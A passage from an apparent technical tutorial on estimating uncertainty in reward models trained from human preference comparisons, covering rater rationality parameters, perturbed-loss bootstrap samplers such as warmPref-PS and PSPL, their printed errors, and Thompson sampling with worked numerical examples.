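| 1 | 0.85 ± 0.49 | 0.69 ± 0.43 | 0.14 ± 0.30 |
| 10 | 0.085 ± 0.049 | 0.085 ± 0.049 | 0.078 ± 0.048 |

With β = 0.1, the comparisons barely change the prior, and the standard deviation falls only from 1 to 0.98. The posterior probability that A is better is 65%, rising to 95% with β = 1 and 97% with β = 10, although the labels are identical. In the last column, which output has the higher estimated reward depends on the assumed β. β now acts as a weight on the comparisons relative to everything else the analyst knows.

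That weight grows with the square of β. When a rater chooses A with probability p, one comparison adds β²p(1 − p) to the curvature. For two nearly equal outputs, p(1 − p) is about a quarter, so with β = 0.1 it takes 400 comparisons to match a prior with a standard deviation of 1. But a higher β also pushes p towards 0 or 1, where p(1 − p) is small. For a given gap, a comparison is most informative about the gap's size when β times the gap is about 2.4, at which point the rater picks the better output 92% of the time. One comparison by a perfectly deliberate and knowledgeable rater is enough to show which of two outputs is better, as Agnihotri and colleagues point out, but further comparisons of that pair add no information about how much better it is.

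In the trajectory setting, where the offline and online feedback both consist of comparisons, doubling β changes the likelihood of the labels in the same way as doubling the prior mean, the spread of the prior and the spread of the rater's error together. When the prior mean is zero and the rater is fully knowledgeable, the assumption about deliberateness is therefore an assumption about how large rewards are likely to be.

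### The floor set by knowledgeability

Suppose next that λ is finite and β is known. More comparisons from one rater then determine ϑ ever more precisely, but the quantity of interest is θ. Even if the analyst knew ϑ exactly, a Gaussian prior with mean zero and standard deviation τ would leave each coordinate of θ with a posterior variance of

1 / (1/τ² + λ²)

and a posterior mean of ϑ × λ² / (λ² + 1/τ²).

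With τ = 1 and λ = 2, the posterior standard deviation of the gap can never fall below 0.447. Adding this source of error to the running example, with β = 1, gives:

| Data from one rater | Gap if λ is infinite | Gap if λ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 14 wins of 20 | 0.69 ± 0.43 | 0.57 ± 0.57 |
| 1,400 wins of 2,000 | 0.85 ± 0.05 | 0.68 ± 0.45 |
| Unlimited, 70% wins | 0.85 ± 0 | 0.68 ± 0.45 |

With infinite λ, a hundred times as many comparisons cut the uncertainty to about a ninth of its original size, but with λ = 2 they cut it only to four fifths. Refitting under random weights would miss the uncertainty that more comparisons cannot remove, because the refits cluster more closely around this rater's ϑ as comparisons accumulate. An algorithm has to add that uncertainty separately, by randomising the term that ties ϑ to θ.

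Adding raters can lower the smallest possible variance. Hao and colleagues and Agnihotri and colleagues note that the model extends to several raters, each with their own β, λ and ϑ. If J raters have independent errors and the same λ, the smallest possible variance is 1/(1/τ² + Jλ²), which gives a standard deviation of 0.16 for ten raters with λ = 2. But independence is a strong assumption. Raters who follow the same misleading instructions, or who all like confident prose, make the same mistake, and averaging their answers does not remove it.

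Agnihotri and colleagues also offer a different interpretation of λ, in which θ describes one user and ϑ describes the population whose preferences make up the dataset. A low λ then means that the user has unusual tastes. Hiring more raters from the population only improves the estimate of ϑ, and the floor remains. The learner needs feedback from the user, such as the numerical scores in the paper's online phase.

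### Estimating deliberateness

Estimating β from the data would help, since the assumed value matters so much. Hao and colleagues propose two methods for doing this, and Agnihotri and colleagues adopt both for preferences. Each method relies on something in demonstrations that a preference dataset lacks.

The maximum-likelihood method finds the β that makes the recorded choices most probable, given an estimate of the expert's reward vector ϑ. Hao and colleagues get this estimate from a regularised least-squares fit to the numerical rewards in the demonstration data. Those rewards fix the scale of ϑ, so the choices can determine β. The method performed poorly when the true β was large, which they attribute to unbalanced data. A very deliberate expert keeps choosing the same few actions, so the rewards of the others remain poorly known.

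An offline preference dataset contains no such rewards. In the running example, every positive β gives the same maximum likelihood, with a gap of 0.85/β. An analyst who fits the gap with β = 1 and then maximises the likelihood over β gets back the assumed value of 1. Adding the N(0,1) prior makes this worse, because the fitted gap is then 0.69 and the second step gives β = 0.85/0.69 = 1.23. Repeating the two steps increases β without limit and shrinks the gap towards zero, because a smaller gap with a larger β fits the labels equally well and incurs a smaller penalty. Agnihotri and colleagues estimate β separately, on the grounds that treating it as another unknown would make the loss non-convex, but the joint loss in this example also has no minimum.

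Averaging the likelihood over the prior for θ is sounder than maximising it. The twenty labels are then 1.6 times as probable under β = 1 as under β = 0.1, and 6.6 times as probable as under β = 10. β = 10 fits poorly because it predicts near-unanimous choices for most pairs, and these labels split 14 to 6. With many pairs, the spread of win rates would make the estimate much more precise. But the quantity being estimated is β times the prior standard deviation, so if the assumed standard deviation is too large by some factor, the estimate of β will be too small by the same factor.

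The entropy method needs no rewards. It counts how often each action appears in the dataset, computes the entropy H of those frequencies, and sets

β̂ = c / H

where c is a constant that the analyst chooses. Entropy is highest when all actions appear equally often and zero when only one appears. This makes sense for demonstrations, where the expert picks the actions. With ten available actions, an expert who chooses at random produces an entropy of ln 10, or 2.30, and one who always takes the same best action produces an entropy of 0. Even here the estimate has no natural unit, since c sets its scale.

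Under Agnihotri and colleagues' definition of a preference dataset, the rater only labels pairs of randomly drawn outputs. How often each output appears therefore depends on the sampling distribution μ and chance, not on the rater. In their experiments μ is uniform over ten outputs, so with enough data the entropy is 2.30 and β̂ is the same for the best and worst raters. Their paper is not fully consistent on this point. The main text describes the recorded outputs as informative about the expert's policy, but the derivation of the loss treats the probability of drawing a pair as a constant, as independent sampling implies.

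Counting only the preferred outputs would make the estimate depend on the rater, but only weakly. With ten outputs and uniform sampling, a rater who chooses at random again gives an entropy of 2.30. With a perfect rater, the preferred output is the k-th worst with probability (2k − 1)/100, and the entropy is 2.11. The estimate β̂ therefore rises by only 9% as the true β goes from zero to infinity. With 20 comparisons, the default in these experiments, sampling noise alone gives the entropy a standard deviation of about 0.11, more than half the difference between the two entropies.

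In the trajectory paper, Agnihotri and colleagues explain the method in terms of net counts. An action's net count is how often it appears on the winning side minus how often it appears on the losing side. Net counts depend on the rater, but they sum to zero because every comparison adds as much to the winners as it subtracts from the losers, so they cannot serve as frequencies without some further rule.

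The outputs in a preference dataset usually come from a language model, so their entropy mostly reflects how varied that model's answers are.

### Why λ is harder still

Hao and colleagues describe λ as "not quite 'estimable'" from a single expert and note that the variance of an estimate of λ could be infinite. Even someone who knew both θ and ϑ would have only one pair of vectors to estimate it from. With one coordinate, the natural estimate of λ² is one over the squared error, and this estimate becomes very large whenever the expert is nearly right.

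Their argument is weaker when the vectors are long, because the model assumes that the errors in different coordinates are independent and equally large. With m coordinates, the natural estimate of λ² is

m / ‖ϑ − θ‖²

Its variance is finite only when m > 4. With 1,000 coordinates, its standard deviation would be about 4.5% of λ², so one expert would be enough if θ and ϑ were both known.

The more serious obstacle is that θ is unknown. Comparisons from one rater can determine only βϑ, and averaging over a zero-mean prior for θ gives each coordinate of βϑ the variance

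β² (τ² + 1/λ²)

With preference data from one rater, we can at best estimate the value of this whole expression. The same value could come from a deliberate rater with accurate knowledge, a less deliberate one with large errors, or a wider prior. Having several raters judge the same outputs would help, because differences between their vectors reveal the part of the error they do not share. The learner cannot detect any shared error without direct evidence about θ.

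Hao and colleagues consider an exact value of λ unnecessary, because their algorithm still beat its baselines with the wrong value. That result concerns the quality of decisions, and the width of the posterior can still be wrong, since the floor in the previous example comes almost entirely from the assumed λ.

### Raters who differ in rationality

With data from many raters, we can at least estimate which ones are more deliberate. Suppose a second group judges A against B and prefers A in 17 of 20 comparisons. Its estimated log-odds are ln(17/3) = 1.73, against 0.85 for the first group. If both groups share a reward, the second group's estimated β is about twice the first's. This ratio doesn't depend on the scale of the reward, but with twenty comparisons per group it is very imprecise.

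*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a survey from a statistical perspective, says that such differences are commonly modeled by giving each rater a separate β. Under the curvature formula, when two outputs are nearly equal, a comparison from a rater with β = 2 counts four times as much in the fit as one from a rater with β = 1. The survey also covers methods that choose whom to ask as well as what to ask, since the value of a comparison depends on the rater.

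Liu, Lu and Sun (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback*, predict β from information about the rater. They motivate this with PRISM, a dataset of feedback from 1,500 people in 75 countries. For a rater with characteristics x, such as age or education, the probability of preferring A is

σ(β(x) × (r(A) − r(B))), where β(x) = ψ₀(x) + γ·ψ(x)

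The analyst fixes the functions ψ₀ and ψ in advance, and the algorithm learns γ together with the reward weights θ. Liu and colleagues require that ψ₀ is not zero everywhere, because otherwise one could double γ and halve θ without changing any probability. Setting ψ₀ = 1 gives a rater whose ψ(x) is zero a deliberateness of 1, and every other rater's deliberateness is relative to that.

The scale therefore comes from a convention about a reference rater, and the absolute level of deliberateness remains unknown. A nonzero ψ₀ does not fix the scale by itself, because the model can still rescale β(x) freely if ψ₀ = 1 and one component of ψ is also constant. Liu and colleagues further assume that the estimates of θ and γ interact only weakly, which tends to rule out such choices.

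Their log-loss is convex in either θ or γ when the other is fixed, but not in both together. They alternate gradient steps on θ and γ and prove convergence from starting points close enough to the true values. They also derive the estimator's large-sample distribution, which gives confidence intervals for rewards without resampling. Anyone who bootstrapped this model instead would have to check that all the refits had converged near the same minimum.

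β(x) can also be negative. Liu and colleagues describe raters with β(x) ≤ 0 as non-expert or even adversarial. But a rater who sincerely wants short answers, in a pool where most people want long ones, would look the same. A model with one shared reward has to treat differences in values as differences in reliability, so it gives such people little weight or turns their votes around. Whether that is acceptable depends on whose reward the developer wants to estimate, and the survey calls this choice of target the central statistical challenge.

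Other recent work relaxes the model in different ways. According to the survey, a 2026 method by Liu and others lets a rater's reliability vary by prompt type, and selects conversations and raters jointly. Lee and others (2026) replace the shared reward with one that depends on information about the rater. In inverse reinforcement learning, which infers rewards from behaviour, Beliaev and Pedarsani (2025) estimate how expert each demonstrator is. Each extension adds parameters that must be estimated from the comparisons, and with few comparisons per rater those estimates are uncertain. A bootstrap that holds the parameters fixed at their estimates omits this uncertainty.

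### When the choice model is wrong

An error in a common β changes only the scale or the weight of the comparisons, but an error in the shape of the choice rule can change the ranking. Suppose each unit of feature 1 is worth 4, each unit of feature 2 is worth 1.5, and the outputs in each training pair differ by one unit of a single feature. Raters follow the Bradley-Terry model with β = 1, except that one label in five is decided by a coin toss. The probability of preferring the better output is then 0.1 + 0.8σ(reward gap), which is 0.886 for feature 1 and 0.754 for feature 2.

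With unlimited data, the plain Bradley-Terry fit takes the log-odds of these figures and gets weights of 2.05 and 1.12. Both are too small, but the first has shrunk much more. As a result, an output with one extra unit of feature 1 scores lower under the fitted reward than an output with two extra units of feature 2, by 2.05 to 2.24, although it is truly better, by 4 to 3. Changing β cannot fix this, because β rescales both weights equally. As the dataset grew, the bootstrap intervals would shrink around 2.05 and 1.12.

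If the random labels all come from a fifth of the raters, fitting a separate rationality parameter β for each rater solves the problem, since those raters get a β near zero. If every rater instead labels at random a fifth of the time, separate β values are not enough and the model needs an explicit lapse rate. The two cases are indistinguishable in a dataset without rater identities.

Direct measurements of this kind of distortion are harder to find than arguments that it occurs. The survey cites earlier work to support its claim that ignoring differences between raters can bias the reward. Pukdee and colleagues simulated a failure of the Bradley-Terry assumption but did not vary rater competence.

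Hao et al. and Agnihotri et al. tested their algorithms on raters who break the assumed choice rule, but they measured the quality of the resulting decisions, not the error in the reward. Hao et al.'s test is harder because their substitute expert departs from the logistic rule. The expert takes the action they believe best with a fixed probability and otherwise chooses at random, so the size of the reward gap does not affect how often they err. Agnihotri et al.'s substitute rater always chooses the output with the higher ϑ·φ, which is what their own model predicts for infinite β. Their test therefore shows how the algorithm performs when β is set too low, but gives little evidence about other kinds of choice. The trajectory paper repeats this test and adds an experiment with Pick-a-Pic, a dataset of more than 500,000 human preferences between generated images. A simulated expert with unlimited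 β and λ labels the online comparisons in that experiment.

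## Sampling reward models by perturbing the training loss

Perturbed-loss sampling randomises both the data terms and the prior terms of the training loss, and treats the minimiser of the randomised loss as one approximate draw from the posterior. Randomising both sets of terms lets it include a chosen prior and the uncertainty from a rater's imperfect knowledge, which refitting under random weights leaves out.

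Hao and colleagues built such a sampler for demonstrations, following earlier work on online learning. Agnihotri and colleagues adapted it to preferences and called it Bootstrapped warmPref-PS (PS for posterior sampling). Their trajectory paper extends it to sequences of actions as Bootstrapped PSPL (Posterior Sampling for Preference Learning).

### The loss before any randomness

In the warmPref-PS setting, a learner starts with N offline comparisons. It then repeatedly chooses an output and receives a numerical score for it. There are two unknown vectors, the true reward θ and the rater's version of it, ϑ. By Bayes' rule their joint posterior is proportional to

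p(scores | θ) × p(labels | ϑ) × p(ϑ | θ) × p(θ)

The MAP estimate maximises this product, or equivalently minimises its negative logarithm, to which each factor contributes one term.

- Score Rₛ for output Aₛ equals θ·φ(Aₛ) plus Gaussian noise with variance σ². The scores therefore contribute a sum of squared errors divided by 2σ².
- Each label follows the Bradley-Terry model with deliberateness β and reward vector ϑ, so it contributes the log-loss log(1 + exp(−β ϑ·dᵢ)), where dᵢ is again the features of the preferred output minus those of the rejected one.
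- The rater's vector ϑ has a Gaussian distribution around θ with standard deviation 1/λ in each coordinate. This gives λ²/2 times the squared distance between the two vectors.
- The prior on θ is Gaussian with mean μ₀ and covariance Σ₀, which gives a quadratic penalty on the distance from μ₀.

Dropping constants, the loss is

L(θ, ϑ) = (1/2σ²) Σₛ (Rₛ − θ·φ(Aₛ))² + Σᵢ log(1 + exp(−β ϑ·dᵢ)) + (λ²/2)‖ϑ − θ‖² + ½(θ − μ₀)ᵀ Σ₀⁻¹ (θ − μ₀)

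The scores depend only on θ and the comparison labels depend only on ϑ, so the comparisons affect the estimated reward only through the third term. If λ is small, they have little effect on θ. Hao and colleagues present this as an advantage, since the learner automatically gives a poor expert little weight. If λ is very large, θ and ϑ are nearly equal and the loss is essentially that of an ordinary penalised reward model. Before any scores arrive, the first sum is empty and the other three terms are the loss for a purely offline dataset.

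In the 14-of-20 example with β = 1, λ = 2 and a standard normal prior on the gap, the minimum is at ϑ = 0.71 for the rater's gap and θ = 0.57 for the true gap. The estimated true gap is smaller because part of the rater's apparent preference may be error.

Agnihotri and colleagues leave σ² out of the first term of their loss, although their model of the scores includes it. The loss is therefore correct only when the noise has a standard deviation of 1, which Hao and colleagues assume from the start. If the true standard deviation were 0.5, each score would count a quarter as much as it should.

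### Randomising each term

The loss has a single minimum, which is the same every time someone computes it. To get a spread of minimisers, the algorithm perturbs each kind of term in its own way:

- It adds independent Gaussian noise ζₛ, with the same variance as the measurement noise, to every score.
- It multiplies the log-loss of every comparison by an independent random weight ωᵢ.
- It moves the centres of the two Gaussian penalties by random amounts θ′ and ϑ′, with covariances Σ₀ and I/λ².

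With draws centred at zero, the perturbed loss is

L′(θ, ϑ) = (1/2σ²) Σₛ (Rₛ + ζₛ − θ·φ(Aₛ))² + Σᵢ ωᵢ log(1 + exp(−β ϑ·dᵢ)) + (λ²/2)‖ϑ − θ − ϑ′‖² + ½(θ − μ₀ − θ′)ᵀ Σ₀⁻¹ (θ − μ₀ − θ′)

Bootstrapped warmPref-PS repeats four steps:

1. Draw a fresh set of perturbations ζₛ, ωᵢ, θ′ and ϑ′.
2. Minimise L′ over θ and ϑ together.
3. Choose the output with the highest reward under the resulting θ.
4. Observe its score, add it to the data and start again.

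An analyst who only wants a spread of reward models from offline data can repeat the first two steps on the same dataset and keep every θ.

In the running example, suppose one draw uses the fourth set of exponential weights from the earlier table of bootstrap draws, which total 11.11 on the wins and 10.36 on the losses, with θ′ = 0.5 and ϑ′ = −0.3. With λ = 2, the minimum is at ϑ = 0.09 and θ = 0.41. The weights make the rater look almost indifferent between the outputs, but in this draw the rater also underrates A by about 0.3, so the sampled true gap is larger than the rater's.

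### Exact for scores, approximate for preferences

If all the data were numerical scores, this recipe would produce exact posterior draws. Let X be the matrix whose rows are the feature vectors of the scored outputs, and R the vector of scores. The posterior for θ is Gaussian with covariance Q⁻¹ and mean Q⁻¹b, where

Q = XᵀX/σ² + Σ₀⁻¹ and b = XᵀR/σ² + Σ₀⁻¹μ₀

Setting the gradient of the perturbed loss to zero gives

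θ = Q⁻¹(b + Xᵀζ/σ² + Σ₀⁻¹θ′)

The perturbations have mean zero, so the mean of θ is the posterior mean. The random part inside the brackets has covariance XᵀX/σ² + Σ₀⁻¹, which equals Q, so the covariance of θ is Q⁻¹QQ⁻¹ = Q⁻¹. Since θ is a linear function of Gaussian variables, it is also Gaussian, and its distribution matches the posterior. Adding ϑ doesn't change this, because the term that links it to θ is also quadratic.

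To check this with numbers, take the earlier case in which outputs A and B each received ten scores with noise of standard deviation 1, and A averaged 0.5 less. The difference between the averages has variance 0.2, or precision 5. With a standard normal prior, the posterior for the gap has mean −2.5/6 = −0.42 and variance 1/6. A perturbed refit gives

θ = (5 × (−0.5 + e) + θ′) / 6

where e is the noise added to the difference and has variance 0.2. The mean is again −0.42, and the variance is (25 × 0.2 + 1)/36 = 1/6.

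The proof doesn't apply to the comparisons. A label is either 0 or 1, so adding Gaussian noise to it makes little sense, and the algorithm instead multiplies each comparison's loss by a random weight. Noise on a score moves the minimum of a squared-error term without changing its curvature, but a random weight changes the curvature, and the log-loss isn't quadratic. The match with the posterior therefore relies on the large-sample argument behind the Bayesian bootstrap and holds only approximately.

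Agnihotri and colleagues say their approximation is challenging to analyze theoretically and rely on experiments. Hao and colleagues compared their approximation with a nearly exact posterior for a two-dimensional reward, but only on the quality of the resulting decisions.

### The prior draws as printed

The exactness proof needs prior draws with the right mean and variance. As printed, each of the papers departs from this in some way.

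Hao and colleagues assume a prior with mean zero and draw θ′ correctly. They draw ϑ′ with variance 1/λ, but the penalty on it has weight λ², so the variance should be 1/λ². This is probably a misprint, since they define the expert's error with variance 1/λ² elsewhere. Used as written, the variance 1/λ would make the samples too wide for λ above 1 and too narrow for λ below 1. For example, given unlimited comparisons, a standard normal prior and λ = 10, the posterior standard deviation of a coordinate is 0.10, but the standard deviation of the samples would be 0.31.

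Agnihotri and colleagues allow a nonzero prior mean μ₀ but centre θ′ and ϑ′ incorrectly. They draw θ′ from N(μ₀, Σ₀), although the penalty already subtracts μ₀, so the perturbed prior is centred at 2μ₀ on average. They give ϑ′ the correct variance but draw it around μ₀ instead of zero, so the rater's vector differs from the true one by μ₀ on average.

The two errors pull in opposite directions. In one dimension, let P be the prior precision and K the precision with which the comparisons determine θ, allowing for the rater's error. In the Gaussian approximation, the samples are then off-centre by

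μ₀ × (P − K) / (P + K)

This equals μ₀ with no data and approaches −μ₀ as comparisons by a knowledgeable rater accumulate. Suppose the prior mean of the gap is 1, and unlimited comparisons by a rater with λ = 100 also imply a gap of 1. The posterior is centred at 1, but the samples would be centred at about 0.

This problem does not arise when μ₀ = 0, a common choice and the one Hao and colleagues make. For any other μ₀, drawing both θ′ and ϑ′ from distributions centered at zero fixes it.

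The perturbed preference term in the warmPref-PS paper also has a wrong sign. For each comparison, it should subtract the logarithm of the summed exponentials from the preferred output's reward, but the paper adds it. If the code did the same, each comparison would push up the losing output's reward as well as the winner's. The derivation in the paper's appendix has the correct minus sign, and the claim that the perturbed loss is convex holds only with that sign. The trajectory paper also has the minus sign but keeps the off-centre prior draws. Agnihotri's doctoral thesis, *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization* (2025), reprints the warmPref-PS loss with both the plus sign and the off-centre draws. The derivation is a better starting point for an implementation than the printed perturbed loss.

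### What the weights do to the centre and the spread

The algorithms draw their weights from different distributions. Hao and colleagues use an exponential distribution with mean 1, as in the Bayesian bootstrap. Bootstrapped warmPref-PS uses Bernoulli(0.5) weights. Agnihotri and colleagues' trajectory paper uses Bernoulli(0.6) weights for offline comparisons and Bernoulli(0.75) weights for online ones.

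Without a prior, only the ratio of the weights' standard deviation to their mean matters. Adding a prior makes the mean itself matter too, because the prior terms have a fixed size and a lower mean weight makes the data count for less against them.

The one-dimensional case shows the effect exactly enough to compare the schemes. Suppose the rater is fully knowledgeable and the prior has mean zero and precision P. Let θ̂ be the maximum-likelihood gap, gᵢ the slope of comparison i's log-loss at θ̂, and I the total curvature there, which is the data precision. The slopes add up to zero, and if the choice model is right, their squares add up to about I. Let the weights have mean m and variance v. Replacing the randomly weighted curvature by its average, mI, gives the condition for a minimum:

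Σᵢ ωᵢgᵢ + mI(θ − θ̂) + P(θ − θ′) = 0

Solving for θ gives

θ = (mIθ̂ + Pθ′ − Σᵢ ωᵢgᵢ) / (mI + P)

The prior draw has variance 1/P, so Pθ′ contributes P to the variance of the numerator. The weighted slopes contribute v times the sum of their squares, or vI. Therefore

sample centre = mIθ̂ / (mI + P) and sample variance = (vI + P) / (mI + P)²

In the same approximation, the posterior has

centre = Iθ̂ / (I + P) and variance = 1 / (I + P)

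The centres agree only if m = 1, and the variances then agree only if v = 1. Exponential(1) weights meet both conditions, but a Bernoulli(p) weight has mean p and variance p(1 − p), so it can't meet both. The following table applies the formulas to the running example with P = 1. The first row differs slightly from the earlier Laplace approximation, 0.69 ± 0.43, because the expansion here is around the maximum-likelihood estimate.

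| Weights | m | v | 14 wins of 20 | 1,400 wins of 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Posterior | – | – | 0.68 ± 0.44 | 0.845 ± 0.049 |
| Exponential(1), Hao and colleagues | 1 | 1 | 0.68 ± 0.44 | 0.845 ± 0.049 |
| Bernoulli(0.5), warmPref-PS | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.57 ± 0.46 | 0.843 ± 0.049 |
| Bernoulli(0.6), PSPL offline | 0.6 | 0.24 | 0.61 ± 0.40 | 0.844 ± 0.040 |
| Bernoulli(0.75), PSPL online | 0.75 | 0.1875 | 0.64 ± 0.32 | 0.845 ± 0.028 |
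| Bernoulli(0.5), doubled | 1 | 1 | 0.68 ± 0.44 | 0.845 ± 0.049 |

With Bernoulli(0.5) weights the main error is in the centre. The samples are centred where the posterior would be if there were half as many comparisons, or if the prior were twice as precise. When I = P, that puts the centre at a third of θ̂ instead of half. The spread is nearly right, because the variance exceeds the correct value by the factor

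1 + IP / (I + 2P)²

which is never more than 1.125. Both errors disappear as the data come to outweigh the prior, which may never happen in poorly covered directions.

By contrast, the PSPL weights produce samples whose centre is closer to correct but whose spread is too small, and more data make this worse. With 2,000 comparisons, the spread is already about as narrow as with the same weights and no prior. PSPL also gives online comparisons 1.25 times the average weight of offline ones, even if the same rater made both and they are equally informative.

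According to a footnote in the trajectory paper, its Bernoulli parameters are the ones that maximise performance. Tuning a learning algorithm this way is legitimate, since a narrower distribution means less exploration and may suit a particular task, but it gives no reason to interpret the samples' spread as a posterior standard deviation.

In warmPref-PS, halving the weight of the comparisons also reduces their influence relative to the online scores, which keep their full weight. In the earlier example, A won 14 of 20 comparisons but averaged 0.5 less than B over ten scores each. With β = 1 and a standard normal prior, the estimated gap was 0.14 ± 0.30, slightly in A's favour. With Bernoulli(0.5) weights, the samples are centred at −0.06 with a standard deviation of about 0.32. In a normal approximation, the share of samples that favour A drops from 67% to 43%.

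### Doubling the weights, and a limit to the repair

The simplest correction for warmPref-PS is to double its weights, so that each comparison has weight 0 or 2 with equal probability. The mean weight becomes 2 × 0.5 = 1, which restores the balance between data and prior, and the variance becomes 4 × 0.25 = 1, which keeps the spread correct at the new scale.

Dividing Bernoulli(p) weights by p always corrects the centre of the samples, but it gives the right spread only when p = 0.5. PSPL uses larger values of p, so its samples would still be too narrow. Switching PSPL to exponential weights would be easier.

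The variance formula also assumes that many comparisons contribute to each estimate. When few do, doubling cannot make up for the effect of dropping them entirely. For example, suppose the gap between A and B has a standard normal prior, and A won the only comparison. The rater is fully knowledgeable and has β = 10, the default in the warmPref-PS experiments. Such a rater is rarely wrong, so the posterior probability that B is better is only 5.5%.

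Half of the Bernoulli(0.5) samples drop the comparison, so they are draws from the prior, and half of those favour B. In the samples that keep the comparison, it almost always decides the sign. Altogether, 25% of samples favour B, with or without doubling. With an exponential weight ω, the minimum is negative only if θ′ < −5ω, which happens 7.1% of the time.

| Method | Share of samples in which B is better |
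|---|---|
| Posterior | 5.5% |
| Exponential(1) | 7.1% |
| Bernoulli(0.5), doubled or not | 25% |
| Bernoulli(0.6) | 20% |
| Bernoulli(0.75) | 12.5% |

This situation is plausible. The default warmPref-PS experiment has 20 comparisons among ten outputs, which form 45 distinct pairs, so most pairs appear once or not at all. The outputs share four features, so comparing one pair gives some information about others, which reduces the effect. The papers give no theoretical reason for preferring Bernoulli weights to exponential ones. Bernoulli weights are mainly a convenience, because dropping comparisons makes each refit smaller.

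### The transition model in PSPL

In the trajectory setting, an action earns a reward and also affects the next state. To plan, the learner needs a transition model η, which gives the probability of each next state given the current state and action. PSPL estimates η together with θ and ϑ.

Its loss therefore includes the negative log-probability of every transition seen online, plus a term for a Dirichlet prior on each set of transition probabilities. Each online episode has one Bernoulli(0.75) weight, which applies to the rater's comparison and all the transitions in both trajectories. The Dirichlet term has no random part. The printed loss includes no offline transitions, although the accompanying text says the visit counts come from all trajectories.

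Leaving the Dirichlet term fixed removes uncertainty where there should be the most. Suppose an action has two possible next states and a Dirichlet(2, 2) prior. Before anyone tries the action, the probability of reaching the first state has a prior mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.22, but the printed algorithm sets this probability to exactly 0.5 in every sample. After ten visits in ten different episodes, seven of which led to the first state, the posterior has a mean of 0.64 and a standard deviation of 0.12, while the samples have a mean of about 0.66 and a standard deviation of 0.07.

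The posterior over the transition parameters η does not need to be approximated. Once the trajectories are known, the rater's labels carry no information about the transitions, so a Dirichlet prior combined with the transition counts gives a Dirichlet posterior. The learner could draw η directly from this posterior and use the perturbed loss only for θ and ϑ.

Each episode of Bootstrapped PSPL then runs as follows:

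1. Draw two independent sets of perturbations and minimise the perturbed loss for each, giving two sampled models of rewards and transitions.
2. Compute the best policy, i.e. the best rule for choosing actions, under each model.
3. Run both policies to produce one trajectory each.
4. Ask the rater which trajectory is better, and add the trajectories and the label to the data.

Sampling two reward models gives the rater two policies to compare. The policies will be alike if the models agree, but if the models disagree, the comparison helps show which model is more accurate.

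The idealised algorithm ends by computing a policy from the MAP estimate. The bootstrapped version instead returns the first policy from one last round of sampling, so its final policy includes random noise that no longer helps exploration. Minimising the loss once more, without perturbations, would give the MAP policy.

### Several raters

With J raters, each has their own vector ϑⱼ and competence parameters βⱼ and λⱼ. The loss needs a separate set of log-loss terms for each rater and a separate penalty linking ϑⱼ to θ:

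Σⱼ [ Σᵢ log(1 + exp(−βⱼ ϑⱼ·dᵢ)) + (λⱼ²/2)‖ϑⱼ − θ‖² ] + ½(θ − μ₀)ᵀ Σ₀⁻¹ (θ − μ₀)

where the inner sum runs over rater j's comparisons. The perturbed version draws an independent ϑⱼ′ for each rater. If the comparisons determine one coordinate of ϑⱼ with precision Iⱼ, they determine the same coordinate of θ with precision

Iⱼλⱼ² / (Iⱼ + λⱼ²)

This cannot exceed λⱼ², the limit set by the rater's knowledgeability, so a fixed number of comparisons gives more information when it is spread across more raters with independent errors.

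The loss must include the prior on θ only once. Hao and colleagues correctly replace only the link term with J copies. Agnihotri and colleagues say in both papers that the entire prior part of the loss becomes M similar terms for M raters. Taken literally, this would count the prior on θ once per rater. With ten raters, a prior standard deviation of 1 would act like one of 0.32, and adding raters would make the learner more certain about θ even before they had judged anything.

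### One optimisation per sample

Each sample requires one complete minimisation, which takes modest computation for a linear reward. The log-losses are convex and the Gaussian terms are strictly convex, so the perturbed loss has a single minimum. Hao and colleagues find it with CVXPY, a general-purpose optimisation package. Starting each search from the previous solution saves time and cannot bias the result.

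The problem is also smaller than it looks. Given ϑ, the best θ has an explicit formula because θ appears only in quadratic terms. Substituting that formula back leaves a weighted logistic regression for ϑ with a quadratic penalty. In one dimension, with μ₀ = 0 and no scores, the penalty is

½ × λ²P / (λ² + P) × (ϑ − θ′ − ϑ′)²

Software that can fit a penalised reward model therefore needs few changes. With several raters, the fits for the individual ϑⱼ are independent once θ is fixed, so they can run on separate machines.

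Agnihotri and colleagues point out that the size of their loss doesn't depend on the number of possible outputs. The size of Hao and colleagues' loss does, because the probability of a demonstrated action involves a sum over all possible actions. But warmPref-PS still has to find the output with the highest sampled reward, which is a separate search problem when the possible outputs are all the texts a language model could write.

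The number of samples needed depends on their use. Bootstrapped warmPref-PS draws one per round and Bootstrapped PSPL draws two per episode, each on a slightly larger dataset than the last. An analyst measuring the uncertainty of an offline reward model needs more. If the samples are roughly normal, a standard deviation estimated from S of them has a relative error of about 1/√(2S), which is about 10% for 50 samples and 5% for 200. Fitting 200 samples is practical for a linear reward on fixed features, but each sample of a neural reward model requires a full training run.

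## Thompson sampling with bootstrapped reward models

The perturbed-loss samplers were designed to choose what to try next, so their theory and experiments concern the quality of decisions. These results are indirect evidence about how well the samplers estimate uncertainty, because a learner can make good decisions even when the spread of its draws is wrong.

The term "posterior sampling" has two meanings. In statistics it means drawing values from a posterior, which an analyst might do 200 times on a fixed dataset to get error bars. In online learning it is also another name for Thompson sampling, a decision rule that repeatedly draws one reward model from the posterior, chooses the output that this model scores highest, observes the result and updates the posterior. The PS in warmPref-PS refers to the decision rule.

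### Regret and the warm start

Regret measures how much reward a learner loses by not knowing the best output from the start. If A* is the best output under the true reward θ, and the learner chooses Aₜ in round t, the cumulative regret over T rounds is

Σₜ (θ·φ(A*) − θ·φ(Aₜ))

Bayesian regret is the average of this sum over the prior for θ, the offline data and the learner's random draws. An offline preference dataset can lower it through a warm start, in which the learner uses the posterior computed from the comparisons as its prior for the first online round.

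The 14-of-20 example shows the size of the effect. With β = 1, a fully knowledgeable rater and a standard normal prior, the posterior for the gap between A and B was 0.69 ± 0.43. Treating it as normal gives these figures for the first round:

| Learner | Chance of choosing B | Expected regret |
|---|---|---|
| Thompson sampling without the comparisons | 50% | 0.40 |
| Thompson sampling with the comparisons | 5% | 0.05 |
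| The same with Bernoulli(0.5) weights, as in warmPref-PS | 11% | 0.08 |
| Always choosing the higher posterior mean | 0% | 0.01 |

Choosing the option with the higher mean gives the best expected score in this round. But a learner that never tries B gets no scores for it, and could go on choosing A forever even if B is better. Thompson sampling sometimes tries B, which slightly lowers the expected score now but shows how good B is. It tries B less often as the evidence for A grows.

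### A bound without offline data

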